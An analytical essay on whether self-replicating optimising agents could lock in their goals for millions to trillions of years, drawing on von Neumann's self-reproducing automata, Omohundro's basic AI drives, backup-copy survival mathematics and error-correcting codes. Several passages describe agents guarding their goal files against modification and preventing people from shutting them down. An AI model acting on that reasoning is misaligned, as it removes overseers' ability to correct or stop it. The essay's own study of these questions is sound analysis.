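# Whether self-replicating optimising agents could lock in their goals over very long horizons

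## The question and the ideas it needs

A replicator is a system that makes copies of itself that can also make copies. An optimising agent is a system that systematically picks actions that serve a goal. Bacteria are replicators, and a chess program is a limited optimising agent. A system that is both could in principle pass a single goal on through any number of descendants. The question is whether such an agent could preserve itself and its goal for millions, billions or trillions of years, and how that would affect which other futures remain possible.

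Imagine a machine about the size of a small factory that digs up ore, smelts it, and builds more machines like itself. A file in its memory sets its goal, to make as many steel bolts as possible, and every new machine receives a copy of that file. Will there still be machines making bolts in a million years?

### Four things that can fail separately

For the answer to be yes, some machines must still work, the file must be unchanged, and the machines must still act on it. They must also have enough control over their surroundings to get ore and energy and to stop anyone from switching them off. Some of these conditions can hold while others fail, though they are easy to confuse.

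A landslide could bury every machine but leave the file intact in a dead memory unit. Damage to the file could change "bolts" to "nuts", and the machines would multiply as fast as before while pursuing a different goal. Control can be lost even when the machines work perfectly and the file is intact, if a rival replicator reaches the ore first or if the people nearby decide they have enough bolts and shut the machines down.

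Behaviour can change even when every bit of the file stays the same. Suppose the machines learn from experience what counts as a bolt, and after some centuries of odd alloys and worn moulds they accept any threaded rod, so their output changes. This is goal drift, a change in what an agent pursues that its earlier self would not have approved. Inspecting the file would not reveal it.

So good evidence about one of the four may be of very little use in judging the others. This problem arises in the research organisation Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), where Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether an institution run by AI systems could keep its values for millions of years or more. They call their arguments about preserving information and resisting disruption solid. They are less certain that the AI systems would keep acting on the preserved values, because they have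 no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### A description used twice

The bolt machine has to build a complete copy of itself, and it is not obvious that any machine can. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in the late 1940s, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The product should then be simpler than the builder, and a line of such machines should degenerate, yet organisms clearly reproduce without degenerating. A machine that carries a full description of itself would also seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

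In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969), Arthur Burks, who edited and completed von Neumann's book on the subject, describes a machine floating on an imaginary lake. Around it floats an endless supply of loose parts: switches, delays, girders, sensors, and devices that grip, cut and weld. The machine stores information on a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder at a joint means 1 and a bare joint means 0.

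Von Neumann's design has three working units. Unit A is a constructor. Given a description of any machine, it collects the parts and builds that machine. Unit B is a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on its contents. Unit C is a controller: it has A build the machine described, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose. Call the three units together D, and write I(D) for a description of D. Loading I(D) into D gives the self-reproducing machine E:

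D = A + B + C

E = D + I(D)

When E runs, A reads I(D) and builds a new D. B then copies I(D), and C inserts the copy into the new D. The offspring is D + I(D), which is another E.

The design avoids the regress because I(D) only has to describe D, not itself. A follows the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the fundamental aspect of the design. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and B's work to the duplication of genetic material, though he thought a natural gene probably holds cues rather than a complete description.

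The bolt machine is a small extension of this design. If the description covers D plus some further device F, the machine reproduces and also builds F. For the bolt machine, F is the bolt-making equipment together with the file that sets the goal. Von Neumann observed that random changes to the description are usually lethal, but a change confined to the F part is not. The machine still reproduces, and Unit B copies the changed description as faithfully as it copied the original, so the machine's descendants build a different device, F′.

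This matters a good deal for lock-in because nothing in the scheme protects the goal, F. Lineages with broken copying equipment die out, which to some extent keeps reproduction reliable, but a lineage with a broken goal can go on reproducing.

The result is also purely logical. Burks says the lake model was meant for questions of control and organisation and is too remote from chemistry and physics to be of much interest there. Its rules of motion were hard to state precisely, so von Neumann moved to a grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, where he could state them. He showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, given unlimited parts and components that work. The result does not cover how often the copying goes wrong or how much energy it takes.

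### Why an agent would guard its goal

If the copying equipment does not protect the goal, the agent might. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the standard case for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Omohundro summarised the reasoning in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). The example below applies it to the bolt machine, with invented numbers.

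1. The machine chooses between actions by predicting where each would lead and scoring the prediction with its utility function. Here the score is the number of bolts ever made.
2. One thing the machine can do is alter its own software, including the goal file.
3. A new goal would steer everything that the machine and its later copies did from then on.
4. The machine has to score that altered future before it makes the change, and so it uses its present utility function.
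5. Say it predicts a million bolts if it leaves the file alone, and half a million bolts plus half a million nails if it gives the two products equal weight. Nails score nothing. The change is worth 500,000 against 1,000,000, and the machine rejects it.
6. Accidents and tampering threaten the same loss, so actions that make them less likely score well too.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concluded that such a system would store its data redundantly, add error detection, spread the data over different places and make copies of itself. An optimising agent that did not start out as a replicator would therefore have a reason to become one.

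The argument depends mostly on step 4. It requires only that the system judge changes by its present goal, not that it have an instinct for self-preservation or an attachment to bolts. A system that judged a change by the goal it would have afterwards could accept almost any change.

Step 1 is also an assumption, and a critic may well challenge it first, since many systems do not work that way. Omohundro's answer is that inconsistent systems waste resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Competitors exploit such faults, so a system that can inspect its own design has reason to remove them first. This creates pressure towards consistency but does not seem to guarantee it, because a system can survive for a long time without being fully consistent. Omohundro claimed only that these tendencies will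 be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Even an agent that fits step 1 perfectly will sometimes have reason to change its goal. The talk lists three cases. First, a utility function might refer to its own stored text. For instance, if it rewards time during which the stored function has the value zero, the agent does best by rewriting it. Second, storage might take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting a part of the function it never expects to use. Third, the agent might add to its goal a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, and show this to a rival as a deterrent. Omohundro credited the third case to Shulman and thought the first two unlikely to matter.

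Duress seems more important over long periods, because an agent with rivals has many chances to be the weaker party in a billion years. Omohundro noted in 2013 that a defeated system would rather accept a modified goal that keeps part of the original than be destroyed, and one with very few resources might agree to change its goals in exchange for more.

Self-preservation is even more conditional. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, where the less capable one may destroy itself to leave the goal to the other. Any single bolt machine is expendable in the same way if the bolts still get made.

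Some goals also permit their own revision. Suppose the machine's goal file contains the instruction "make whatever the town council currently orders". Switching from bolts to nails when the council orders it is then not goal drift, because the earlier machine's goal already allowed the switch. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes values with a built-in procedure for reflection and change among those that could persist. Omohundro's argument still applies to an agent with such values, but it implies that the agent will protect the procedure, even if the product changes every week.

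### Two definitions of lock-in

Suppose all four things hold and the bolt machines spread over a planet. People would say the planet's future is locked in, and they might mean either of two things.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". His examples are extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman borrow his wording to say that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

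The Forethought report's own definition of lock-in is based on prediction. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability. For example, if twenty outcomes each had a 5% chance in the morning, and by evening two of them share 98% between them, the feature became locked in during the day. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give, one who had watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still could not foresee things like the weather.

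The definition by prediction works better for self-copying machines. If we say "impossible to change", we have to specify who is unable to change it. The bolt machine is physically able to edit its own goal file but predictably won't, and whether that counts as an inability depends on what "can" means. Finnveden and his co-authors rejected Ord's wording because this question gets hard with entities built to disprefer certain changes. MacAskill makes the same objection about rulers who could reform their society at any time but never do, which he considers one of the central cases.

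The definition by prediction does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, or a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already heard most of the arguments. Ord's wording handles the second distinction better, since the thoughtful society could still change course. MacAskill points out that nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant", so there is no clear boundary between lock-in and ordinary cases of early events shaping later ones.

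It also separates lock-in from the survival of any agent. Human extinction counts as lock-in. If the bolt machines strip a living planet bare and then break down, they have locked in a dead planet even though no machine is left to pursue their goal. Conversely, a single bolt machine that works for a billion years on an asteroid nobody else will ever visit has kept its goal perfectly but locked in almost nothing.

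### Heat and four lengths of time

Thermodynamics limits all this activity. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's atoms would look the same from outside; iron dust scattered through a hillside has far more of them than a neat row of bolts. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. A machine can still turn dust into bolts, but it has to raise the entropy somewhere else by at least as much. To do this, it uses up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and turns it into heat. Energy does not disappear, so a machine that draws power and cannot get rid of heat grows hotter until it fails. Computing also produces heat, because erasing a bit releases a minimum amount, called the Landauer limit. Any system that keeps moving, calculating or repairing itself therefore needs a supply of free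 energy and somewhere to dump its heat. A file in a vault needs very little of either until someone has to repair it, so storing a goal takes far less energy than pursuing it.

How hard lock-in is depends heavily on how long "long" is, and four spans cover the cases of interest.

The bolt machines could stay where they are for a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about spans of roughly this length, because a society could last that long on Earth in complete stagnation, with no new technology that might upset its values.

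According to the Forethought report, the Sun's expansion will end life on Earth in a few billion years, while MacAskill estimates that the planet will stay habitable for only hundreds of millions. Machines may tolerate conditions that kill animals, but an agent with plans spanning billions of years will eventually have to leave Earth, so it cannot stagnate before it develops spaceflight.

A trillion years is more than seventy times the current age of the universe. Over that time, alien civilisations become a serious possibility, and Finnveden and his co-authors think they are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable order. There may also be physical events that nobody knows about, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years.

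A machine could be nearly certain to survive a trillion years and still have no chance of surviving forever. It is likely to survive any finite period if its yearly chance of destruction is small enough. Over an infinite period, however, any constant yearly chance above zero makes eventual destruction certain. Surviving forever also requires a supply of free energy that never runs out.

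## Backup copies and the arithmetic of surviving forever

Suppose there is only one bolt machine, and each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down for good. This yearly chance of ending, given survival so far, is called the hazard rate. The machine will very likely last ten thousand years, but it has a 37% chance of lasting a million and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million. In general, the chance of surviving n years at a constant hazard rate h is (1 − h)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

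So the hazard rate has to fall. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out the conditions for anything that "survives" by staying in some given state, such as a species, a civilisation or the contents of a hard drive. If the risks in successive years are h1, h2, h3 and so on, the chance of surviving all of them is

P = (1 − h1)(1 − h2)(1 − h3)...

When h is small, multiplying by (1 − h) is nearly the same as multiplying by e^(−h), so P is roughly e raised to minus the sum of all the risks. P is above zero if and only if that sum is finite and no single year brings certain death.

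Shrinking risks are therefore not enough to make surviving forever possible. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) includes an example where the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first two is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of surviving the first n is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the hazards shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving them all is exactly 1/2.

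Eubanks measures a series of falling risks like the second one in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would be equally dangerous in total. In one of his examples, facing the falling risk forever is as dangerous as facing the first year's risk for 2.5 years.

### How many copies it takes

Eubanks's practical way to make the risk fall is to add copies. An archivist starts with data on one hard drive, and any drive has a 50% chance of failing within a year. Each year she adds one drive in a separate location and replaces any that failed, so year n begins with n working drives. She loses the data only if all n fail in the same year, which has a chance of 1/2^n. The chance that the data last forever is

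P = 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × ... ≈ 0.289

This amounts to 1.79 years at risk. Nearly all the risk comes at the start, and data that have lasted ten years have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever being lost.

That is a remarkable result for such bad drives, but by year one trillion the archivist needs a trillion of them. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that the number of copies only has to grow like a logarithm. Let µ be the chance that one copy fails in a year, and N(t) the number of copies in year t. If copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in year t is µ^N(t), and the sum of these chances must be finite. Now set N(t) = log_a t, which means one more copy each time the age of the scheme multiplies by a. Then

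µ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a µ)

The yearly risk is now a power of t, and the exponent is negative because µ is below 1. The sum of these yearly risks is finite only when the exponent is below −1, which requires a to be smaller than 1/µ.

If each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a year, then a, the factor by which the age grows between added copies, must be below 100. At a = 100, the risk of losing every copy in a year is 1/t at age t, and these risks add up to infinity, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. At a = 10, the risk falls to 1/t², which has a finite sum, so the chance is above zero. No working schedule is the slowest possible, because delaying one addition by a year still leaves a chance above zero.

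To see how few copies this is, suppose the bolt machines keep complete backups in separate places, each with a machine and its goal file. Each backup has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the machines rebuild any losses at the end of the year. They start with three and follow the schedule

N(t) = 3 + 2 ln t / ln 100

which is the same as 3 + log10 t. The chance of losing everything in year t is then one in a million divided by t².

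| Age in years | Copies | Chance of losing all copies that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10^−12 |
| 1 million | 9 | 10^−18 |
| 1 billion | 12 | 10^−24 |
| 1 trillion | 15 | 10^−30 |

Adding up the risk over all years to infinity gives about 1.6 in a million, more than half of it from the first year. (The formula gives fractions of a copy between the rows. Rounding up to whole copies lowers the total to about 1.1 in a million.)

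The number of copies has to keep growing only if they must survive forever. A fixed set of nine would keep the risk of losing them all over a trillion years to about one in a million. For any finite period, however long, a modest fixed number is enough, as long as the copies fail independently and somebody rebuilds the lost ones.

Replacing lost copies also takes little work. Sandberg and Armstrong calculate how fast the survivors must copy themselves to stay on schedule, and conclude that the rate is bounded and falls with time. The conclusion is right, but their formula seems to divide by µ, the share of copies lost, where it should divide by 1 − µ, the share that survives. With the correction, the copying factor tends to 1/(1 − µ), or about 1.01 in the example. A set of fifteen backups loses one roughly every seven years and does not need a sixteenth until year ten trillion.

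Physics allows much faster growth than this. Sandberg and Armstrong note that the number of copies could grow as fast as the cube of time, because light speed confines them to an expanding sphere, until the expansion of the universe puts further material out of reach. Much later, there may be no usable energy to rebuild copies, or no stable matter to store them in.

### One cause that reaches every copy

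If there is also a one-in-a-billion chance each year of a common-cause failure, a single event that destroys or corrupts all copies together, extra copies do not help against it. The hazard rate can then no longer fall below one in a billion per year. The expected life of the whole scheme drops from infinity to about a billion years, and the chance of reaching a trillion years is about 10^−434.

By the 32nd year, with four or five copies in place, the shared danger is already the larger of the two, and each later copy adds almost no protection. Eubanks's example of such a danger is a giant comet hitting the planet. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common causes to dominate in practice. They also show that partial overlap is much less harmful. If half the backups always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, the bolt machines need 28 copies instead of 15 at a trillion years.

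A small shared cause of failure can greatly increase the chance that all components fail. If ten components each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10^−20. If just 1% of each component's failure risk comes from a cause that takes out all ten, that chance rises to about 10^−4.

One in a billion is an invented figure, but Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, put a similar upper limit, about one per billion years, on outside catastrophes that would permanently sterilise a planet. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but that does not by itself show such catastrophes are rare, since nobody is around to observe a planet where life did not last. They relied instead on Earth's rather late formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If something regularly sterilised whole regions of space, most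 observers should live on planets that formed earlier.

Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that this does not follow. At a constant rate of catastrophe, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting five billion years, so the formation date carries no information about the rate. The inference works only for a catastrophe that also prevents later planets from forming, which vacuum decay would do but an asteroid would not. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Because this scenario sets Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, Kent's objection seems weakest in the case that matters most for widely scattered backups. Their limit is still only an upper limit, and it excludes disasters that an advanced technology brings on itself.

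### What copies have in common

The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple failures from shared root causes. Under guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, engineers look for them among components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Self-copying machines are close to the worst case by these criteria. Every bolt machine has the same mission, comes from the same line of manufacturers and gets the same maintenance, so only the environment can easily differ.

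Location is the easiest thing to vary between copies, but even that is harder than it sounds. Altman and Landau (2024), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, simulated digital archives under disk errors, company failures, recessions and wars. With only independent disk errors, five copies and a yearly check were enough to preserve a collection for a century. Without checks and repairs, no reasonable number of copies prevented serious losses. When frequent shocks removed three servers at once, even nine copies with monthly checks could not protect a collection for ten years, though eight copies with weekly checks might. Fast repair can therefore make up for a disaster that destroys some of the copies, because it replaces them before the next disaster, but it cannot help if all the copies are destroyed at once.

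The repair system can itself be a shared cause of failure. If every backup uses the same faulty program to check whether the others still work, none will detect the losses. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several independent repair systems, with another system to replace those that fail, and so on up a slowly growing tree. They admit that flaws in the overall design would still limit this scheme.

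It is easier to keep copies in different places than to keep them from sharing software flaws. In *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article on digital storage, David Rosenthal points out that a bug in a set of identical systems can damage the same data in each of them. A mix of different systems is safer but costs more to buy and run. Rosenthal also criticises the usual reliability models for assuming that errors are uncorrelated and software has no bugs, when real-world studies find both correlated errors and bugs. He thinks these models can at best estimate the minimum rate of data loss.

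The obvious remedy is to have different people write different programs for the same job, and experiments have tested how well this works. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-interception program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. They ran 48 versions, in three programming languages, on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

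Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the versions in threes and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the errors of individual versions, but the remaining failures seem to come from an error that versions share, since the count stays close to 419 across the worst 5% of groups.

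Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar across 224 programming problems and twelve language models (AI systems trained on text). Groups of five programs achieved only 0.44 of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and less than 0.3 when one model had written all five. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so counting providers can overstate how diverse the models are.

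These comparisons depend on what counts as chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are harder than others, two unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. This matters more for measuring how alike two models are than for a bolt machine's survival, since a problem too hard for every version destroys them all, whether or not their designs have anything in common. The possibility of such problems does suggest that a new design may not help.

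All the coding agents also worked from one specification, and some of their shared failures came from a passage that could be read two ways. The bolt machines' shared goal could likewise make them fail together, even without an outside disaster. Suppose they discover a theory that would let them build a furnace producing twenty times as many bolts, but they give the theory only a 10% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the furnace will wreck any machine that installs it. A machine that cares only about the expected number of bolts will install it anyway, since a 10% chance of twenty times the output is worth twice the present output. Every machine has the same goal and the same evidence, so they all install the furnace, and there is a 90% chance that they are all destroyed.

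### Variety against a fixed goal

Eubanks distinguishes two broad strategies for long survival. A system can exist as many independent copies that reproduce with variation, as living things do, or it can remain a single system that survives by predicting its surroundings better and better.

He compares them with a game in which each turn is safe or deadly, and a player can take part or sit it out. Taking part in a safe turn adds a year of life. Suppose every odd-numbered turn observed so far has been safe, but turn 999 is deadly. A single player that has learned the rule "odd turns are safe" takes part and dies. In a varied population, some members happen to sit out turn 999 without knowing it is deadly, and they multiply afterwards.

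The single player has to find the deeper rule before the exception kills it. It also has to predict its own behaviour, since a system that can rewrite itself might drop the rule that keeps it alive. Eubanks links this difficulty to Turing's halting problem. He thinks both strategies can work, but that the varied population is more robust.

Eubanks's measure of survival is too broad for lock-in, though, because a lineage can keep reproducing after its goal has changed. The variation that makes the copies independent can also change the goal, and preventing those changes makes the copies somewhat less independent.

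Eubanks raises a version of this problem at the end of his paper, for self-copying interstellar probes. If the probes can vary, they may evolve into something that competes with the civilisation that built them, but if their designers somehow remove the variation, the probes cannot adapt to unexpected conditions. He suspects there may be no level of variation that avoids both problems.

That may be too pessimistic. The bolt machines could combine the two strategies: they could vary their locations, materials, furnaces and software while leaving only the goal file unchanged, and each could also be good at prediction. This would probably lower the shared hazard a good deal. But somebody would then have to check that very different machines reading the same file still pursue the same goal. The furnace problem would also remain, because a bet that looks good to one machine will look good to all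 of them.

### Guessing the hazard rate that is left

A forum post from 2025 puts everything that could end a locked-in state into one number, k, the chance that it ends in any given year. If k is constant, the expected number of complete years is

(1 − k) + (1 − k)² + (1 − k)³ + ... = (1/k) − 1

With k at one in a million, this is 999,999 years. The number covers deliberate endings as well as catastrophes. An agent might end the state because it has found a better way to serve its goal, which would be a sign of competence rather than failure.

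The author guesses, with about 50% confidence, that k lies between one in a trillion and one in 100,000, so the expected duration could be anywhere from about 100,000 to a trillion years. Neither bound on k is well supported. The upper bound comes from the 99.999% reliability that telephone and power systems aim for, but that figure measures temporary outages rather than how long a system survives. The author describes the lower bound as somewhat of a wild guess. The author also expects k to start high while the agent is weak, fall as the agent expands, and perhaps rise again when it meets other civilisations.

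The author came away thinking that locked-in states would be somewhat shorter than expected. But uncertainty about k pulls the expected duration the other way. Suppose someone is 99% sure that k is one in a million and gives a 1% chance to one in a trillion. The expected duration is

0.99 × 1 million + 0.01 × 1 trillion ≈ 10 billion years

Almost all of this comes from the 1% case. Averaging the two values of k before applying the formula would give only about a million years, which is 10,000 times shorter.

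The expected duration of ten billion years is useful for adding up the total harm or benefit of a lock-in, but it is a poor guide to how long the lock-in will probably last. There is an even chance that the state ends within about 700,000 years, and only about a 1% chance that it lasts longer than ten million. Rosenthal makes a similar complaint about storage systems sold with an average time to data loss of 2.4 million years, because three in ten of them could still lose data in their first year.

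Survival would also be evidence for the lower value of k. If the bolt machines were still running after ten million years, the person who began with a 1% credence in that value should be more than 99% sure of it.

That credence is reasonable only if all shared causes of failure together have a yearly chance of one in a trillion or less. The one-in-a-billion common cause from earlier would rule this out and cut the expected duration from ten billion years to about eleven million.

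## Error correction and language models that reproduce

Backups of the goal have to stay accurate as well as survive disasters. If a stray particle flips a bit in the goal file and the machines copy the error, the goal can still be lost.

### Majority votes

An error-correcting code stores data with redundancy, so that a machine can detect and restore damaged parts. In the simplest code, repetition, the machine stores every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If the middle bit flips, the machine reads 101, takes the majority and writes 111 back. It loses the original bit only if at least two of the three copies flip before the next repair.

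Suppose the machine's description and goal file come to 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Without protection, about a million bits flip in the first year alone. Now let the machine store nine copies of every bit and repair them once a year. An error gets through only if at least five of the nine flip in the same year. There are 126 ways to pick five out of nine, so the yearly chance for any one bit is about

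126 × (10^−6)^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−28

Multiplying by 10^12 bits and a billion years gives 1.3 × 10^−7, or about a one in ten million chance of even a single uncorrected error. The same calculation for other numbers of copies gives:

| Copies of each bit | Expected uncorrected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 billion |
| 5 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 0.035 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−7 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10^−13 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the errors by a factor of roughly 300,000.

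Repairing the copies matters as much as having them. If the machine repaired its nine copies every thousand years instead of every year, it would make about 126,000 errors on average in a billion years. If it never repaired them, then after a million years about 43% of the bits in each copy would be wrong, and a vote among the nine would be wrong about a third of the time. Gács (1986) notes more generally that information stored anywhere during a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

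The Forethought report cites a similar estimate in its comments. A reader had asked how much redundancy a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) would need to last a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden took an error rate for ordinary computer memory, 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, and assumed a majority vote once a day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five, it has a 99.99% chance of having none. He then multiplied by five again to keep copies at separate sites, in case whole copies were lost, for a total of 25 petabytes.

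The bolt machine needs nine copies, compared with five in Finnveden's estimate, because its bits flip about 180 times as often and it repairs them once a year instead of once a day. Both estimates assume that somebody supplies power and replaces worn hardware. On a magnetic drive left untouched for a billion years, all the copies may fade together, and voting among them could not then recover the data.

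Using 25 times the storage for all its data would be a heavy burden for an agent, but doing so only for the goal file and a few other crucial files would take little extra space.

### Codes that need less storage

Repetition uses more bits than necessary, so the machine could instead arrange nine bits in a three-by-three square and add a check bit to each row and column, chosen so that every line has an even number of 1s. If one of the nine flips, its row and column both come out odd, and the machine can restore the bit where they cross. This takes 15 bits, while triple repetition takes 27. A hundred-by-hundred square needs only 200 check bits for 10,000 bits of data, but two flips in the same square can prevent the machine from correcting the error, and a large square is more likely to have two.

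With repetition, pushing the chance of error towards zero takes more and more copies of each bit. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem says that better codes can avoid this. If the message is long enough, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. For bits that flip independently with chance p, the amount of data that each stored bit can carry has the limit

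C = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At p = 10^−6 this is about 0.99998. So in principle the bolt machine could protect its file for a year with about 0.002% extra storage, whereas nine copies take 800% extra. To protect the file for more years, it needs a smaller chance of error each year, which it can get by coding the data in longer blocks with the same proportion of check bits.

The theorem does not say how to build such a code. According to Forethought, the best present codes come close to the limit.

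### Computing with parts that fail

So far the machine has only stored its file. To make bolts it also has to compute, and the circuits that take the votes can themselves make mistakes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine made of error-prone parts could still be reliable.

His starting point is to run three identical machines on the same data and take a majority vote of their answers. Let η be the chance that any one answer is wrong, and ε the chance that the voting component makes a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that the output is wrong is

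η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong. If ε is below 1/6 and the machine repeats the vote at each stage, the error settles slightly above ε. For example, if the voting components fail 8% of the time, the error settles at about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss.

Voting alone therefore cannot make the output more reliable than the last component that handles it. Tripling everything at each step would also take far too many components, about 2 × 10^76 for a calculation 160 steps deep.

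Von Neumann's better design carries each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as 0 if at most 7% are. Each operation makes the wires in a bundle slightly less uniform, so a restoring stage follows. In its simplest form, this stage shuffles the wires and takes the majority value from groups of three, which moves a bundle that is 90% on closer to 100%. The machine then fails only if a large share of the wires in one bundle go wrong together.

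This design also has a limit, because no bundle is large enough to make it reliable if each component fails at least 1.07% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about two of every ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that 25% more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He thought this was impractical with the components of his day.

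The size of the bundles has to grow only as the logarithm of the number of operations. A computation that takes w operations on perfect parts takes roughly w log w on faulty ones. Von Neumann himself offered the logarithm as a plausible surmise, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits the rigorous proof to Dobrushin and Ortyukov. In practice, going from 10^12 operations to 10^24 only doubles the overhead on each operation, so a very long life adds little to the cost of computing reliably. (Each correction also gives off some heat, because it erases the wrong value.)

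Shuffling the wires requires connections that run across a bundle, which gets awkward in a large machine. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes a three-dimensional grid that avoids this problem. Its cells are error-prone and each reacts only to cells near it, but the grid can reliably simulate any error-free row of cells.

### What the guarantees assume

These results require the data to be discrete. A stored 1 that has faded to 0.9 is easy to restore, because 0.9 is not one of the allowed values. If every value were allowed, 0.9 might be the value originally stored, and nothing would mark it as an error.

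*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) applies error correction to neural networks that reproduce. Each unit adds up its inputs with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. The totals are whole numbers, so a disturbance of less than one half never changes whether a unit switches on. Norton built a network of 143 units that reproduces by von Neumann's plan, with copies that match bit for bit in every generation, and checked the proofs by computer. By contrast, a trained network that outputs an approximation of its own weights would lose some information each time it copied itself.

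In Norton's networks, repeating every unit protects the totals against noise of any size. Repetition also protects against units that give the wrong output, but only below a certain error rate, which is lower for units with more inputs.

Forethought notes that nearly all AI systems already run on discrete numbers and discrete computation can imitate continuous computation as precisely as needed. The requirement therefore seems easy to meet.

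The assumption that errors are independent is harder to justify. Forethought considers it fair for small hardware faults but not for something like a meteor that destroys a whole computer. Von Neumann assumed that each component has a constant chance of failure whatever its inputs and history, but he called this assumption unrealistic. He also warned that errors can persist in a machine's memory. In one of his examples, a simple memory fires at every other moment. After one error, it fires at the wrong moments until another error occurs.

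The same can happen to the goal file. If five of the nine copies of a bit ever flip in the same year, the repair overwrites the four correct copies, and from then on the code preserves the wrong value just as reliably.

### Eigen's error threshold

Living things have another way to preserve information, because badly copied organisms tend to die. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for this to work. The original version of a replicator can hold its own against its mutants only if

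(1 − u)^L σ > 1

Here L is the number of symbols in the replicator's description and u is the chance of miscopying any one of them, so (1 − u)^L is the chance of an exact copy. The factor σ is how many times faster the original reproduces than its average mutant. If the original has ten times as many offspring as its average mutant but only one in twenty is an exact copy, the mutants take over. The formula ignores rare mutations back to the original and assumes a large population.

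The error threshold is the value of u at which the left-hand side equals 1. For small u, the longest description that selection can maintain is about ln σ / u symbols. If the original reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants and copying makes one error per thousand symbols, the limit is about 2,300 symbols.

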